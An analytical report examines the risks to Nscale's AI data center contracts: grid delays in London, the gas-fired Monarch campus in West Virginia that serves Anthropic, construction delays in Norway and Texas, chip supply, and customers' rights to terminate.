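Part of Loughton's difficulty is local. The engineering consultancy Buro Happold (2026) described mounting infrastructure constraints on London's data centers. London had about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity running in 2025 and could have as much as ten times that by 2050, based on grid connection data. Some UK projects face waits of close to a decade for enough power, according to The Next Web.

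Ofgem said in June that similar pressures were emerging internationally. The research company Sightline Climate estimated that 26% of data center capacity was delayed in 2025, and that 30% to 50% of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be late, Pratty reported. These estimates include delays caused by equipment shortages and local opposition as well as power, so they do not show how often the grid is the cause. In the United States, some developers are turning to on-site gas generation to avoid waiting for grid connections.

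Nscale is probably right that the London problem does not directly affect its other contracts. Its large projects for Microsoft in Texas, Norway and Portugal use different networks, so a late upgrade in London cannot delay their power. The "other expansion sites" it is considering in Britain are more likely to face delays because they would have to go through the same connection process, although waits may be shorter away from London.

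Work that other companies had to do delayed Loughton's power by several years. Nscale runs the same kind of risk wherever it sells computing capacity before the electricity is available.

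## On-site power at the West Virginia campus

Nscale's largest contract, with Anthropic for up to $44.6 billion, depends on a gas-fired power plant that Nscale has yet to build at the Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia. That contract makes up 43% of the $103.4 billion total, while Loughton probably accounted for 3% at most. *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the payments cover six years. That is about $7.4 billion a year, or 11 times Nscale's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

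Nscale plans to generate all of Monarch's electricity on the campus. This avoids the wait for a grid connection that held up Loughton, but Nscale has to deliver a large power plant as well as a data center.

### The site and its purchase

The campus covers up to 2,250 acres near the town of Point Pleasant, although some reports give 2,380. The project began in August 2023, when the Texas developer Fidelis New Energy announced a 1-gigawatt data center campus there that would run on hydrogen, according to Cleanview's project profile, *Monarch Compute Campus*. Adams's *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands* reports that state economic development officials first approved the project that year. By early 2026, natural gas had replaced hydrogen in the plan.

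At the start of 2026 Fidelis and 8090 Industries founded American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp) to own and run the campus, according to BeBeez's *Nscale acquires 8GW Monarch Compute Campus* (2026). On 16 March AIPCorp (2026) announced that Nscale had agreed to buy it. A week earlier, 8090 had co-led Nscale's $2 billion funding round. Because 8090 had an interest on both sides of the sale, the purchase is weaker evidence of the site's quality than a deal between unconnected companies would be.

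AIPCorp planned to have 2 gigawatts of power in the first half of 2028, according to Chowdhry in *Nscale Acquires American Intelligence & Power To Build Full-Stack Hyperscaler*. EdgeIR's *Nscale moves into power with AIPCorp deal* gave the capacity as up to 8 gigawatts by 2031. The first phase will run on gas, although EdgeIR described the power as clean and renewable. Nscale would need about 3,200 of its chosen engines to reach 8 gigawatts, and its permit application covers 864 for the main power plant. Most of the 10-gigawatt power pipeline in the S-1 therefore depends on later phases of Monarch that the application doesn't cover.

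### Engines and electrical equipment

The plant will use reciprocating engines, which burn gas to drive pistons, much as a car engine does. Each turns a 2.5-megawatt generator. *Point Pleasant data center* (Ross, 2026) describes the design, based on the permit application. The first phase has three H-shaped buildings with four wings each, and a "power node" of 72 generators supplies each wing. Together the 864 generators can produce 2.16 gigawatts. Another 120 engines, nearly all diesel, are for emergency power, fire pumps and other support.

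Nscale's website lists 1.38 gigawatts of computing capacity for the first phase, or 460 megawatts per building. Anthropic's contract is also for 460 megawatts, so Nscale seems to need one building and its 288 generators to serve Anthropic, not the whole 2.16-gigawatt plant.

Before the sale, AIPCorp contracted Caterpillar and its regional dealer, Boyd CAT, for 2 gigawatts of gas generators, according to EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia*. Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* reported that deliveries were to start in late 2026. Buying AIPCorp therefore gave Nscale a place in Caterpillar's order book, which may have been worth as much to Nscale as the land. Neither Nscale nor Caterpillar appears to have announced that the first generators have arrived.

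Delivering all 864 between December 2026 and June 2028 would take about 45 a month. Anthropic's building alone would need about 15 a month over the same period, and more in practice, because Nscale must leave time to install and test them.

The engines will work alongside batteries. Thousands of chips working on the same task can raise or lower their power use together within a fraction of a second, faster than an engine can respond. Many other generators and users absorb such swings on a public grid, but a plant with no grid connection needs batteries or similar equipment. Marcellus Drilling News reported that AIPCorp's order included battery storage but did not give its size. The campus also needs transformers, switchgear and a control system that keeps hundreds of generators synchronized. News reports name no suppliers for this equipment.

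### The gas pipeline

The local gas utility, Hope Gas, is responsible for the pipeline. On 4 March 2026 it announced a privately funded $250 million line in Mason County (ENR, *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction*). In June the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) was still reviewing a construction permit for the pipelines to the campus (Marcellus Drilling News, *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County*, 2026). By late October the state had approved a pipeline for the campus (Johnson, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*, 2026).

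Opposition continued after the approval. Johnson interviewed a couple in neighboring Putnam County whose off-grid farm lies on the route. Disputes over land access can slow a pipeline even after regulators approve it, although Johnson did not report that this one was late.

The pipeline must be large. If the three buildings used 1.38 gigawatts for computing and another 20% for cooling and other equipment, the engines would burn about a third of a billion cubic feet of gas a day, as much as well over a million average American homes use. This assumes that the engines turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is typical for their kind. The region has plenty of gas because West Virginia lies on the Marcellus shale, one of the most productive gas fields in the United States. The pipeline's capacity and completion date matter more, but news reports of the project don't include either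 of them or mention a gas purchase contract.

### The air permit

Nscale applied to the DEP for a construction permit on 20 April 2026 through a subsidiary, Monarch Cloud Campus LLC. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, which has concerns about the plant's pollution, told Ross that the DEP first decides whether the application is complete, then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit. The public has 30 days to comment on the draft. Clearing and grading can generally go ahead in the meantime, but Nscale can't install the engines without the permit.

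According to *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026), a column published on 1 December, the DEP's preliminary review found that the plant could meet the air-quality rules. The DEP does not appear to have issued a final permit by then, more than seven months after the application.

A smaller dispute in the same state gives some idea of the timing. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Final Determination* on the Ridgeline gas plant in Tucker County dates the complete application to 9 April 2025 and the public notice to 18 June. The DEP issued the permit on 15 August, just over four months after the application was complete. Tucker United, the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy and the Sierra Club then challenged the decision before the state's Air Quality Board. They argued in their *Notice of Appeal* (2025) that the DEP had wrongly allowed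 critical information about the permit to remain confidential.

Monarch could face a similar appeal. In November the Sierra Club named it as a likely major source of pollution, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026). Meadows reported that the DEP's review put the plant's potential emissions of hazardous air pollutants at about 619 short tons a year, which makes it a major source under federal rules. About 299 tons would be formaldehyde, which forms when an engine burns gas incompletely. The federal threshold for a major source is 10 tons a year of any one such pollutant, or 25 tons of all of them combined.

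The DEP can still grant a permit if the plant crosses the threshold, but stricter rules apply. Meadows objected that the Sierra Club used potential emissions, while actual emissions would depend on how Nscale ran the plant. The objection is fair as it applies to the ranking, but it does little to reduce the risk of delay, because regulators also base permits on potential emissions. An appeal could delay the engines, or Nscale could end up installing them under a permit that the board might still change.

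### State rules and local opposition

Monarch is a microgrid, a local network of generators and users that can run without the public grid. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, a 2025 law, made it easier for microgrids to supply large data centers directly and limited local governments' power to restrict these projects. Nscale (2026) described Monarch as the first AI microgrid in the country to receive state certification, so it was certified before Nscale bought the campus.

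Refusal by a county or town is a common cause of delay for American data centers, and the law removes it. Johnson reported that local governments in West Virginia were passing resolutions and proposing ordinances on data centers, but one landowner on the pipeline route doubted that these would mean much under the state law. The state also has a financial reason to want Monarch built. According to Meadows, the state treasurer's office estimated that Monarch and a second planned data center could bring the county's schools about $90 million a year.

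State support has not exempted Nscale from environmental rules. In July the DEP found that rain had overwhelmed the construction site's stormwater and erosion controls, which contributed to flooding and sediment in a neighboring residential area (Schulz, 2026, *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding*). Work was continuing in September, when the site manager said that Nscale was close to starting on the buildings (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*).

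| Step | Supplier or authority | Latest reported status | Still undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | Caterpillar, Boyd CAT | 2 GW on order, with deliveries due from late 2026 | Arrival of the first engines |
| Batteries | Caterpillar, according to Marcellus Drilling News | On order | Size and delivery date |
| Transformers, switchgear and controls | Not named | Not reported | Suppliers and delivery dates |
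| Gas pipeline | Hope Gas | State approval by October 2026 | Capacity and completion date |
| Gas supply | Not named | Not reported | Purchase contract and price |
| Air permit | West Virginia DEP | Favorable preliminary review by 1 December 2026 | Final permit |
| Microgrid certification | State of West Virginia | Complete by March 2026 | None |
| Buildings | Nscale | Site preparation in September 2026, with vertical work "soon" | Completion date |
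| Grid link | None | No public plans | Whether Nscale will seek one |

### The opening date

The date for Monarch's first power seems to have slipped already. In March, Nscale planned to provide capacity in phases from late 2027 and to have the first 2 gigawatts in the first half of 2028, according to Peck's *Nscale, Microsoft partner on large-scale campus in West Virginia*. In August, the Norwegian report *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the expected start of operations at the campus. But the S-1 in September put the first power in the first half of 2028, when Nscale had earlier planned to have all of the initial 2 gigawatts.

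Nscale's page about the campus has changed too. An earlier version listed 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity for the first phase, "with delivery targeted by early 2028", and more than $20 billion of planned investment. A later version lists 1.38 gigawatts, no delivery date, and more than $69 billion. The increase may come from including chips rather than from a cost overrun. The earlier investment works out to about $15 billion per gigawatt, which would roughly cover buildings and power, while the later one is about $50 billion per gigawatt, which is closer to the full cost with chips.

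### From Microsoft to Anthropic

Microsoft was the first prospective tenant. On 17 March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that the two companies had signed a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at Monarch, the entire first phase as Nscale then described it. BeBeez noted that such letters are generally not binding. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, in the newsletter measuredai, called the structure asymmetric because Microsoft could withdraw, while Nscale and its lenders carried the risk of building the campus, partly covered by guarantees from Nvidia.

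The letter shows that Microsoft was willing to consider renting from a very large gas-fired site in West Virginia, so an objection to gas power in itself is a less likely reason for leaving the one in Loughton, Essex.

In August Anthropic signed a contract for 460 megawatts at the same campus. That leaves 920 megawatts, or two buildings, in the first phase, which is less than the full amount Microsoft discussed. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale appears to have announced what became of the letter of intent, and Cleanview's profile still lists Microsoft as the customer. Anthropic has since exercised its right to negotiate for one of the two remaining buildings. In October DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* relayed a report that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another contract of the same size. If they sign it, 460 megawatts will remain, about a third of what Microsoft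 discussed, and Microsoft would have to take much less, wait for a later phase, or go elsewhere.

This was probably a good exchange for Nscale, because it replaced a preliminary agreement with a signed contract. It also suggests that Nscale can find another customer for a site that has a believable date for power, though it had not found one at Loughton. But a second Anthropic contract would raise Monarch's share of Nscale's total contract value to about 60%, and that share would depend on one power plant.

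### On-site power compared with waiting for the grid

Nscale can do little to speed up the network upgrade at Loughton, but at Monarch it chooses the suppliers and can pay for faster work, and several steps can proceed at once. Each power node serves one wing with about 115 megawatts of computing, so Nscale could open the first wing while it was still installing engines for the next. Because Anthropic's service term starts batch by batch, a late wing need not delay payment for one already running.

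This flexibility does not apply to the air permit or the gas pipeline, because all twelve wings need both. A few months' delay to either would set back the whole campus, even if every engine arrived on time.

Once the plant is running, individual engine failures should be manageable. Suppose Anthropic's building needs 460 megawatts for its chips and another 20% for cooling and other equipment. That would take 221 of its 288 engines, leaving 67 spare. If 8% of the engines were out for maintenance or repair, about 265 would still be available. A failure that affects many engines at once, such as a fault in the controls or a loss of gas pressure, is a greater concern. In December 2022, extreme cold sharply reduced gas production in Appalachia just as demand for heating rose. The diesel engines could support some equipment in an emergency, but nothing published about the campus suggests that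 they could run the chips.

Gas prices are a much smaller risk. At $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for Anthropic's building would cost about $165 million a year. That is around 2% of the $7.4 billion that Anthropic could pay, so even if the price doubled, it would do far less damage than a month without power.

A grid connection would protect Nscale against some of these failures, but Cleanview found no public plans for one. Project Tamarack, a campus Starwood Digital Ventures plans in the same county, will also need 2.16 gigawatts but will draw its power from the grid, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *$12B Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* (2026). If Nscale later decided it needed the grid as a backup, it would have to apply for a connection and wait for any upgrades, possibly behind Tamarack.

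## Construction and chip timetables at the other sites

Microsoft's contracts, worth up to $43.8 billion, depend mainly on sites at Narvik in northern Norway, Barstow in Texas and Sines on the Portuguese coast. No grid delay like Loughton's has been reported at any of them, but each needs finished buildings, cooling and tens of thousands of chips before Microsoft starts paying in full.

The table is based on Computer Weekly's March 2026 list of sites, with updates from later reports. It leaves out Loughton and the Monarch campus.

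| Site | Planned power | Chips | Customer | Owned or leased | First promised date | Latest date | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | 52,000 GB300 in the 2025 plan; over 30,000 Vera Rubin added in 2026 | Microsoft | Owned, after starting as a venture with Aker | End of 2026 | Later than 2026, no new date reported | Three buildings under construction, none running in July 2026 |
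| Barstow, Texas | 234–240 MW | About 104,000 | Microsoft | Leased from Ionic Digital | By about April 2027 | Start in third quarter of 2027 | No running capacity reported |
| Sines, Portugal (first order) | About 20 MW | 12,600 GB300 | Microsoft | At Start Campus's site | Not reported | Not reported | Probably running |
| Sines, Portugal (second order) | Not reported | Over 66,000 Vera Rubin | Microsoft | At Start Campus's site | Late 2027 | Late 2027 | Chips not yet due |
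| Keflavik, Iceland | 15 MW | About 4,600 | Not reported | Not reported | 2026 | 2026 | Opening not confirmed |
| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW, with plans for 60 | Not reported | ByteDance | Owned | Second quarter of 2025 for the 60 MW | About six months late in October 2026 | 6.4 MW running |
| Korgen, Norway | 250 MW | None announced | None announced | Land held with Aker | None | None | Waiting for a power allocation in October 2025 |
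| Fauske, Norway | 13 MW grid connection | None announced | None announced | Land bought with Aker | None | None | Land purchase in 2025 |

Korgen and Fauske are part of Nscale's power pipeline, so a delay at either site would not affect the $103.4 billion of contracts. Korgen needs power from Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator (BeBeez, 2025). The Fauske site is a former trotting track (BeBeez, *Nscale and Aker buy land in Fauske, Norway, for data center*, 2025).

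Sines is probably the most valuable of the Microsoft sites. If the $43.8 billion includes Microsoft's earlier contracts ($14 billion for Texas and Sines and $6.2 billion for Narvik), about $23.6 billion is left for the later orders of some 96,000 Vera Rubin chips at Sines and Narvik. That is about $246,000 a chip, close to the $231,000 average for all of Nscale's future chips. On this estimate, the second order at Sines is worth about $16 billion, and Nscale will not start installing those chips until late 2027.

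### From cleared ground to paid service

Building a large data center in the conventional way takes 24 to 36 months, according to Computer Weekly. Prefabricated modules can arrive within months, and in mid-2024 Nscale bought Kontena, which makes them.

Contractors first level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell. Meanwhile, electricians build a substation, which lowers high-voltage power to a level the building can use, and install switchgear and backup generators. Contractors then install the cooling. The newest Nvidia systems need liquid piped directly to the chips, so the pipes and pumps must be clean and leak-free before any servers go in. Engineers then test the power and cooling together under an artificial load.

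The chips arrive only after that, already mounted in racks. Technicians connect thousands of them with a fast network and run them hard for days or weeks to find faulty parts. The customer then runs its own tests and accepts the capacity. The site may earn nothing until the customer accepts, even if the chips work.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), from a research group that tracks large data centers, uses satellite images to date the first ground clearing at Narvik to July 2023 or earlier. The first building began to rise at least two years later, in August 2025. By the end of May 2026, its cooling looked complete and workers were installing backup generators beside it, while cooling work continued on the other two buildings. Images from 5 July showed little change. Epoch AI believed that none of the three buildings was running, though satellite images can't show whether racks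 are already installed inside.

### What Nscale controls at a leased site

At Narvik and Glomfjord, Nscale is the developer and can hire more workers or change contractors. At Barstow it is a tenant of Ionic Digital, and at Sines the Portuguese developer Start Campus owns the land. In such arrangements, the landlord usually supplies the power, the shell and often much of the cooling, while the tenant orders, installs and tests the chips and gets the customer to accept them. If the landlord is late, the tenant can press it and may have a claim for damages, but it usually can't take over the work, and its own customer will still hold it to the promised date.

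The dates for Texas are hard to reconcile. Sacra describes the 2025 agreement as deploying the 104,000 chips over 12 to 18 months, which would have ended by about April 2027. Computer Weekly gave the third quarter of 2027 as the start. If both are right, the project has slipped by at least several months. But Computer Weekly may have the wrong year, because the optional 700-megawatt second phase was due to begin in late 2027, and starting both phases within months of each other would be odd.

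Microsoft has since turned that second phase down. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the existing Texas agreement would continue. The expansion could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). Nscale does not appear to count options in its contract value, so it loses future growth but the $103.4 billion total should not change.

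### The delay at CoreWeave's developer

On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. It blamed construction delays at a data center it was leasing from a third-party developer. Press reports identified the developer as Core Scientific and the site as Denton, Texas. CoreWeave had tried to buy Core Scientific, which would have given it control of the construction, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer less than two weeks before the forecast cut.

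Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that the customer had agreed to a later delivery schedule and that CoreWeave would keep the full value of the contract. CoreWeave lowered the midpoint of its revenue forecast by about $150 million, or 3%, and its shares fell about 16% the next day. It finished the year with revenue of about $5.1 billion.

This is partly encouraging for Nscale, because a customer that badly needs computing power may prefer to wait rather than start again elsewhere. But CoreWeave had dozens of other data centers bringing in revenue, and Nscale does not. At $120,000 a chip, the Texas contract would be worth about $12.5 billion, or $550 million a quarter over an average term of 5.7 years. A three-month delay in Texas would therefore postpone revenue of more than three times what the whole company earned in the third quarter of 2026.

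### Narvik's later date

In 2025 Nscale and Aker aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik by the end of 2026. OpenAI was part of the project but later withdrew. Microsoft took over as the customer and expanded its agreement in April 2026. In May, Nscale no longer expected to complete the campus in 2026. National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway* reported that Nscale had moved the date to use Vera Rubin chips, which a spokesperson called a "deliberate decision made jointly with Microsoft".

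The explanation is plausible. Vera Rubin contracts appear to be worth about twice as much per chip, so both companies had a reason to wait, and Microsoft had just enlarged its order. Five banks and agencies also committed $790 million to the project that month. The satellite images offer some support because the first building was well advanced with half a year to go, but they do not show that the other two would have been ready. A new chip would also be a convenient reason to give if the date was already slipping. Nscale linked the later opening at Loughton to newer chips as well, although that site also had planning delays.

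Epoch AI nonetheless projects that two of the buildings will be fully running by the end of 2026, with 92 megawatts for computing equipment. The computing power it projects for them equals that of about 30,000 Vera Rubin chips at Nvidia's published speed, which matches the size of Microsoft's April order. Epoch AI therefore expects the chips to be running in 2026, while Nscale gave those same chips as its reason for finishing later. Some could arrive early, but the projection looks optimistic because Nscale knows more about its delivery dates than anyone can learn from satellite images.

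A further 115 megawatts at Narvik is less certain because lenders have not yet promised the $790 million that would pay for it, which Nscale (2026) described as "uncommitted". Nscale has set up a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to run the buildings once they open, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

### Fire, leaks and labor problems at Glomfjord

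Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, a village of about 1,000 people on the Norwegian coast, is for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The project is small, but it is the best documented case of Nscale building its own data center. In October 2026 it was at least six months behind schedule, with 6.4 of its 30 megawatts running, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* (Wilkins, 2026).

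Earlier accounts described the site as further along. Datacenter Forum said it was already operating at 30 megawatts and expanding to 60, and Sacra gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expansion's opening date. The 30 megawatts may have been the power supply left from the site's time as a crypto mine. Nscale would still have needed new cooling and electrical equipment to run AI chips on it.

Sources disagree about what went wrong. According to Wilkins, Bloomberg attributed most of the delay to costly, avoidable mistakes, including major cooling leaks, labor problems and a large electrical fire. A source who spoke to the trade publication DCD played down the accidents, according to ServerNews. The December 2025 fire destroyed electrical distribution equipment, but temporary generators kept the cooling running and the project lost little time. Workers fixed the leaks within weeks. The source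 added that Nscale had warned the customer about the delay and paid no penalties.

If the DCD source is right about the fire and the leaks, they can't explain the six-month delay, so ordinary construction must have been slow. EconoTimes also mentions local regulations. The labor problems also suggest slow construction. Workers told Bloomberg about extremely long shifts without proper training or safety procedures, and Norwegian labor inspectors found personnel records that listed some workers by first name only. Nscale then needed hundreds more workers in a village with few free hotel rooms, so it hired the *Kalmar*, a 500-bed barge once used to detain migrants.

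The missing 23.6 megawatts are only about 1.7% of Nscale's active and contracted capacity. The delay matters more as evidence about Nscale's ability to build, because Narvik is nearly eight times as large and Monarch is larger still. Construction obstacles in Norway and Britain were also among the reasons reported in December for postponing the share sale, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026).

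### The supply of chips

Nscale had contracts for about 194,000 Vera Rubin chips before it signed with Anthropic. Narvik and the second order at Sines account for roughly 96,000. Texas probably accounts for most of the other 98,000, since 104,000 chips are planned there and some of them will be Vera Rubin. If so, all three of Microsoft's main sites are waiting for the same chip from the same supplier.

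Nvidia has good reasons to deliver chips to Nscale. It owns shares in the company, has lent it money and backs about $860 million of its lease obligations. But according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, Nscale acknowledges in its S-1 that these ties do not remove supply-chain risk and that the latest chips could arrive late. Nvidia also has similar ties to Nscale's rivals. Computing's *AI-native clouds are built on borrowed time and money* notes that it made a further investment in CoreWeave in 2026. Sacra warns that larger competitors with bigger purchase commitments could leave Nscale short of chips.

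Nscale needs the chips and the building to be ready at about the same time. If the chips are late, it pays rent or interest on a hall that earns nothing. If the building is late, it may own chips that are losing value in storage, because customers pay less for older models. Switching to a newer chip partway through construction can avoid the second problem, but it makes the opening date depend on supply in the new product's first months. Newer chips can also need more power. Epoch AI's figures for Narvik imply about 3.1 kilowatts of computing equipment for each Vera Rubin chip, while Nscale's plans for the GB300 allowed 2.2 kilowatts including cooling, so a hall designed for the GB300 would hold fewer Vera Rubin chips.

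### The sites that Nscale has delivered

Most of Nscale's finished sites are in other companies' buildings. When Nscale filed its S-1, Glomfjord, which is only partly open, was probably the only running site it had developed itself. The company had more experience installing and running chips than developing sites, and it needs that experience at both leased and owned sites.

One of the running sites was in Portugal and probably housed the first order at Sines, whose 12,600 chips would make up about half of the 25,000 then in service. Keflavik may have opened as well. Deutscher's summary of the S-1 placed a running site in Ireland, but Computer Weekly's list had two locations in Iceland and none in Ireland, and the $1.4 billion loan that Nscale (2026) announced in February was for chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. "Ireland" looks like a mistake for Iceland, although the site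 could be Nscale's other leased space in Iceland rather than Keflavik. Published accounts of the amended S-1 do not name the two data centers that Nscale brought into service after August.

In September, The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* acknowledged Nscale's rapid growth but presented its unfinished sites as a weakness in the case for its valuation. Nscale is behind when measured against its own revenue plan. In March, documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for fundraising showed projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming that Nscale completed its purchase of the West Virginia site, according to The Information.

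To reach $1.5 billion in revenue in 2026, Nscale would need almost $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, seven times its third-quarter revenue. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for the year would be about $475 million, less than a third of the plan. The $30 billion for 2027 was never realistic. It is well above the $18.1 billion that Nscale later showed investors as its annual revenue with all its contracts running at once, and the West Virginia campus will have no power before 2028.

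## Customer concentration and the right to terminate

Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's $103.4 billion in contracts. Anthropic can cancel its share if Nscale fails to finance the Monarch campus or opens it late, so a long delay there could remove tens of billions of dollars from the total rather than just postpone the revenue.

### The two large customers and everyone else

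Microsoft's contracts allow for payments of up to about $43.8 billion through 2033, and Anthropic's for up to $44.6 billion over a reported six years. That leaves about $15 billion of the $103.4 billion total for all other customers.

The Anthropic contract almost certainly exists. Aker, which owns a large stake in Nscale, confirmed in a regulatory announcement that there was a contract of roughly $45 billion at Monarch, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Aker did not name the customer, but Anthropic later identified itself. Resvoll (2026), in *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*, reported that Anthropic described extensive obligations to Nscale in the prospectus for its own share sale.

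Anthropic's contract for the Monarch campus made Nscale less dependent on Microsoft, which would otherwise have accounted for 74% of the contract total at the end of August instead of 42%. But Anthropic will pay nothing for Monarch before the campus opens, in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, Microsoft's share of revenue is likely to rise as its sites in Norway, Texas and Portugal start up.

Some of the other $15 billion comes from companies with financial ties to Nscale. Figure AI agreed to rent chips in a deal that also gives Nscale a stake in Figure. Nvidia is a customer as well as a supplier and investor, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on the S-1. 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026) puts the capacity leases between Nvidia and Nscale at $1.2 billion. These contracts are weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unconnected company,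 because Nscale's own investment may fund part of the customer's rent, or the customer may be supporting a company it partly owns.

金融界 reported that the S-1 does not mention ByteDance, although Nscale's Glomfjord site is for that company. The omission probably makes little difference to the total, since Glomfjord is small.

The split had barely changed by November. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reported a new total of $105.8 billion and named Anthropic as the biggest customer. If Microsoft's maximum was also unchanged, the two companies still made up about 84% of the total.

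### Who pays Nscale now

One customer supplied 52% of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. 金融界 reported that Nscale declined to name the customer in the S-1. In 2025, Microsoft supplied about 73% of revenue, or $24 million. Nscale earned only about $12 million in the fourth quarter, so Microsoft must have been a paying customer before it signed most of its large contracts.

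The unnamed customer was probably Microsoft again. Its first order at Sines appears to account for about half of the 25,000 chips that Nscale had running in August. If each chip earns $120,000 over 5.7 years, that order would bring in about $133 million every six months, so $73 million would fit a site that started partway through the period.

The fall from 73% to 52% is weak evidence of a lasting shift towards a broader customer base, because the amounts involved are small. Microsoft's contracts average several billion dollars a year, while revenue from all other customers was at most $68 million in the first half of 2026.

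### Anthropic's right to leave

According to 李, Anthropic can terminate its contract if Nscale doesn't meet delivery milestones and strict standards for continuous service. 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) reports more specifically that Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing or does not bring the project into operation on time.

The financing condition might let Anthropic leave long before the opening date, even if the engines are arriving on schedule and construction is going well. Nscale had no binding commitments for the money when it filed the S-1, and in November it still needed at least $30 billion for the campus.

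The service standards still apply after a data center opens, so even active contract value is not entirely safe. A long failure of Monarch's gas supply or control system could lose Nscale revenue during the outage and also put the rest of the contract at risk.

News reports do not give the milestone dates or the time Nscale would have to correct a failure. It is also unclear whether Anthropic could cancel only the late part of the order. Anthropic's capacity should fill one building with four wings, each worth about $11 billion of the contract. A missed date would put about $11 billion at risk if Anthropic could cancel only the late wing, and up to $44.6 billion if it could cancel the whole order.

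The Nscale contract is Anthropic's eighth major deal for computing capacity, according to Forkast. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* lists others with Fluidstack, for $50 billion, and SpaceX, for $45 billion. So many deals suggest that Anthropic badly needs computing power and might prefer waiting for a late building to ending the contract. But if it did leave, it would still have plenty of capacity coming from elsewhere.

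### Microsoft's terms

Much less is known about Microsoft's right to leave. 凤凰网 reported that some of Nscale's large customer contracts could end if Nscale does not raise enough money to build the data centers. It did not say whether any of these were Microsoft's.

| Term | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payments | $44.6bn | $43.8bn |
| Duration | Six years, starting separately for each batch of capacity | Payments through December 2033 |
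| Termination if financing fails | Yes | Not reported |
| Termination if a site is late | Yes | Not reported, though Microsoft terminated at Loughton |
| Standards for continuous service | Yes, with a termination right | Not reported |
| Compensation for delay | Not reported | Not reported |
| Right to supply capacity from another site | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prepayment | Not reported | Not reported |

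Microsoft's contracts with other neoclouds give some idea of what it might have agreed with Nscale. Under its 2025 contract with Nebius, Microsoft can cancel a batch of capacity if Nebius misses the delivery date and can't offer a substitute. Its $9.7 billion contract with the Australian company IREN, also signed in 2025, includes a 20% prepayment and lets Microsoft terminate if IREN delivers late. It would be surprising if Nscale, which has a shorter record than either company, had persuaded Microsoft to give up such rights altogether.

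A right to substitute another site would let Nscale keep an order when one location failed, but it may have been of little use at Loughton. The chips there were meant to support Azure services across the UK, so capacity in Norway or Texas might not have met the same need, and Nscale had no other large British site ready for them.

Microsoft has acted differently at each site. It agreed to a later date at Narvik and ordered more chips there. In Texas it kept its existing agreement but turned down an expansion. At Loughton, where the delay was much longer, it left. Computer Weekly described the Loughton deal as separate from Microsoft's larger contract of October 2025, which may explain why Microsoft could leave Loughton without affecting that contract. Separate agreements limit the damage from a single failed site, but they also make it easier for Microsoft to drop the weakest sites.

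### How a late site removes contract value

A late site reduces contract value if payments end on a fixed date, or if the delay gives the customer a right to terminate and the customer uses it.

The fixed end date of December 2033 may already matter at Sines, where Nscale plans to start installing the second order in late 2027. The order is worth roughly $16 billion, or about $220 million a month over the six or so years between those dates. If Microsoft's payments must stop in December 2033, each month of delay would cost Nscale about that much, even if Microsoft never used a termination right.

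A customer with a termination right can compare its contract price with the price of similar capacity elsewhere before deciding whether to terminate or wait. CoreWeave's customer at Denton chose to wait. Good alternatives were probably hard to find in November 2025, when the Denton delay became public.

If Monarch misses a milestone when the market price of similar computing power is 20% below Anthropic's contract price, Anthropic could save about $8.9 billion over six years by switching providers. It could also stay and ask for a discount of that size, which would reduce the value of Nscale's contract. If prices had risen instead, Anthropic would have a good reason to wait out the delay.

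The risk to Nscale is greater than the chance of a delay alone would suggest, because customers are most likely to leave when computing power has become cheaper, and a replacement customer would then pay less too.

### Customers who left and the companies that replaced them

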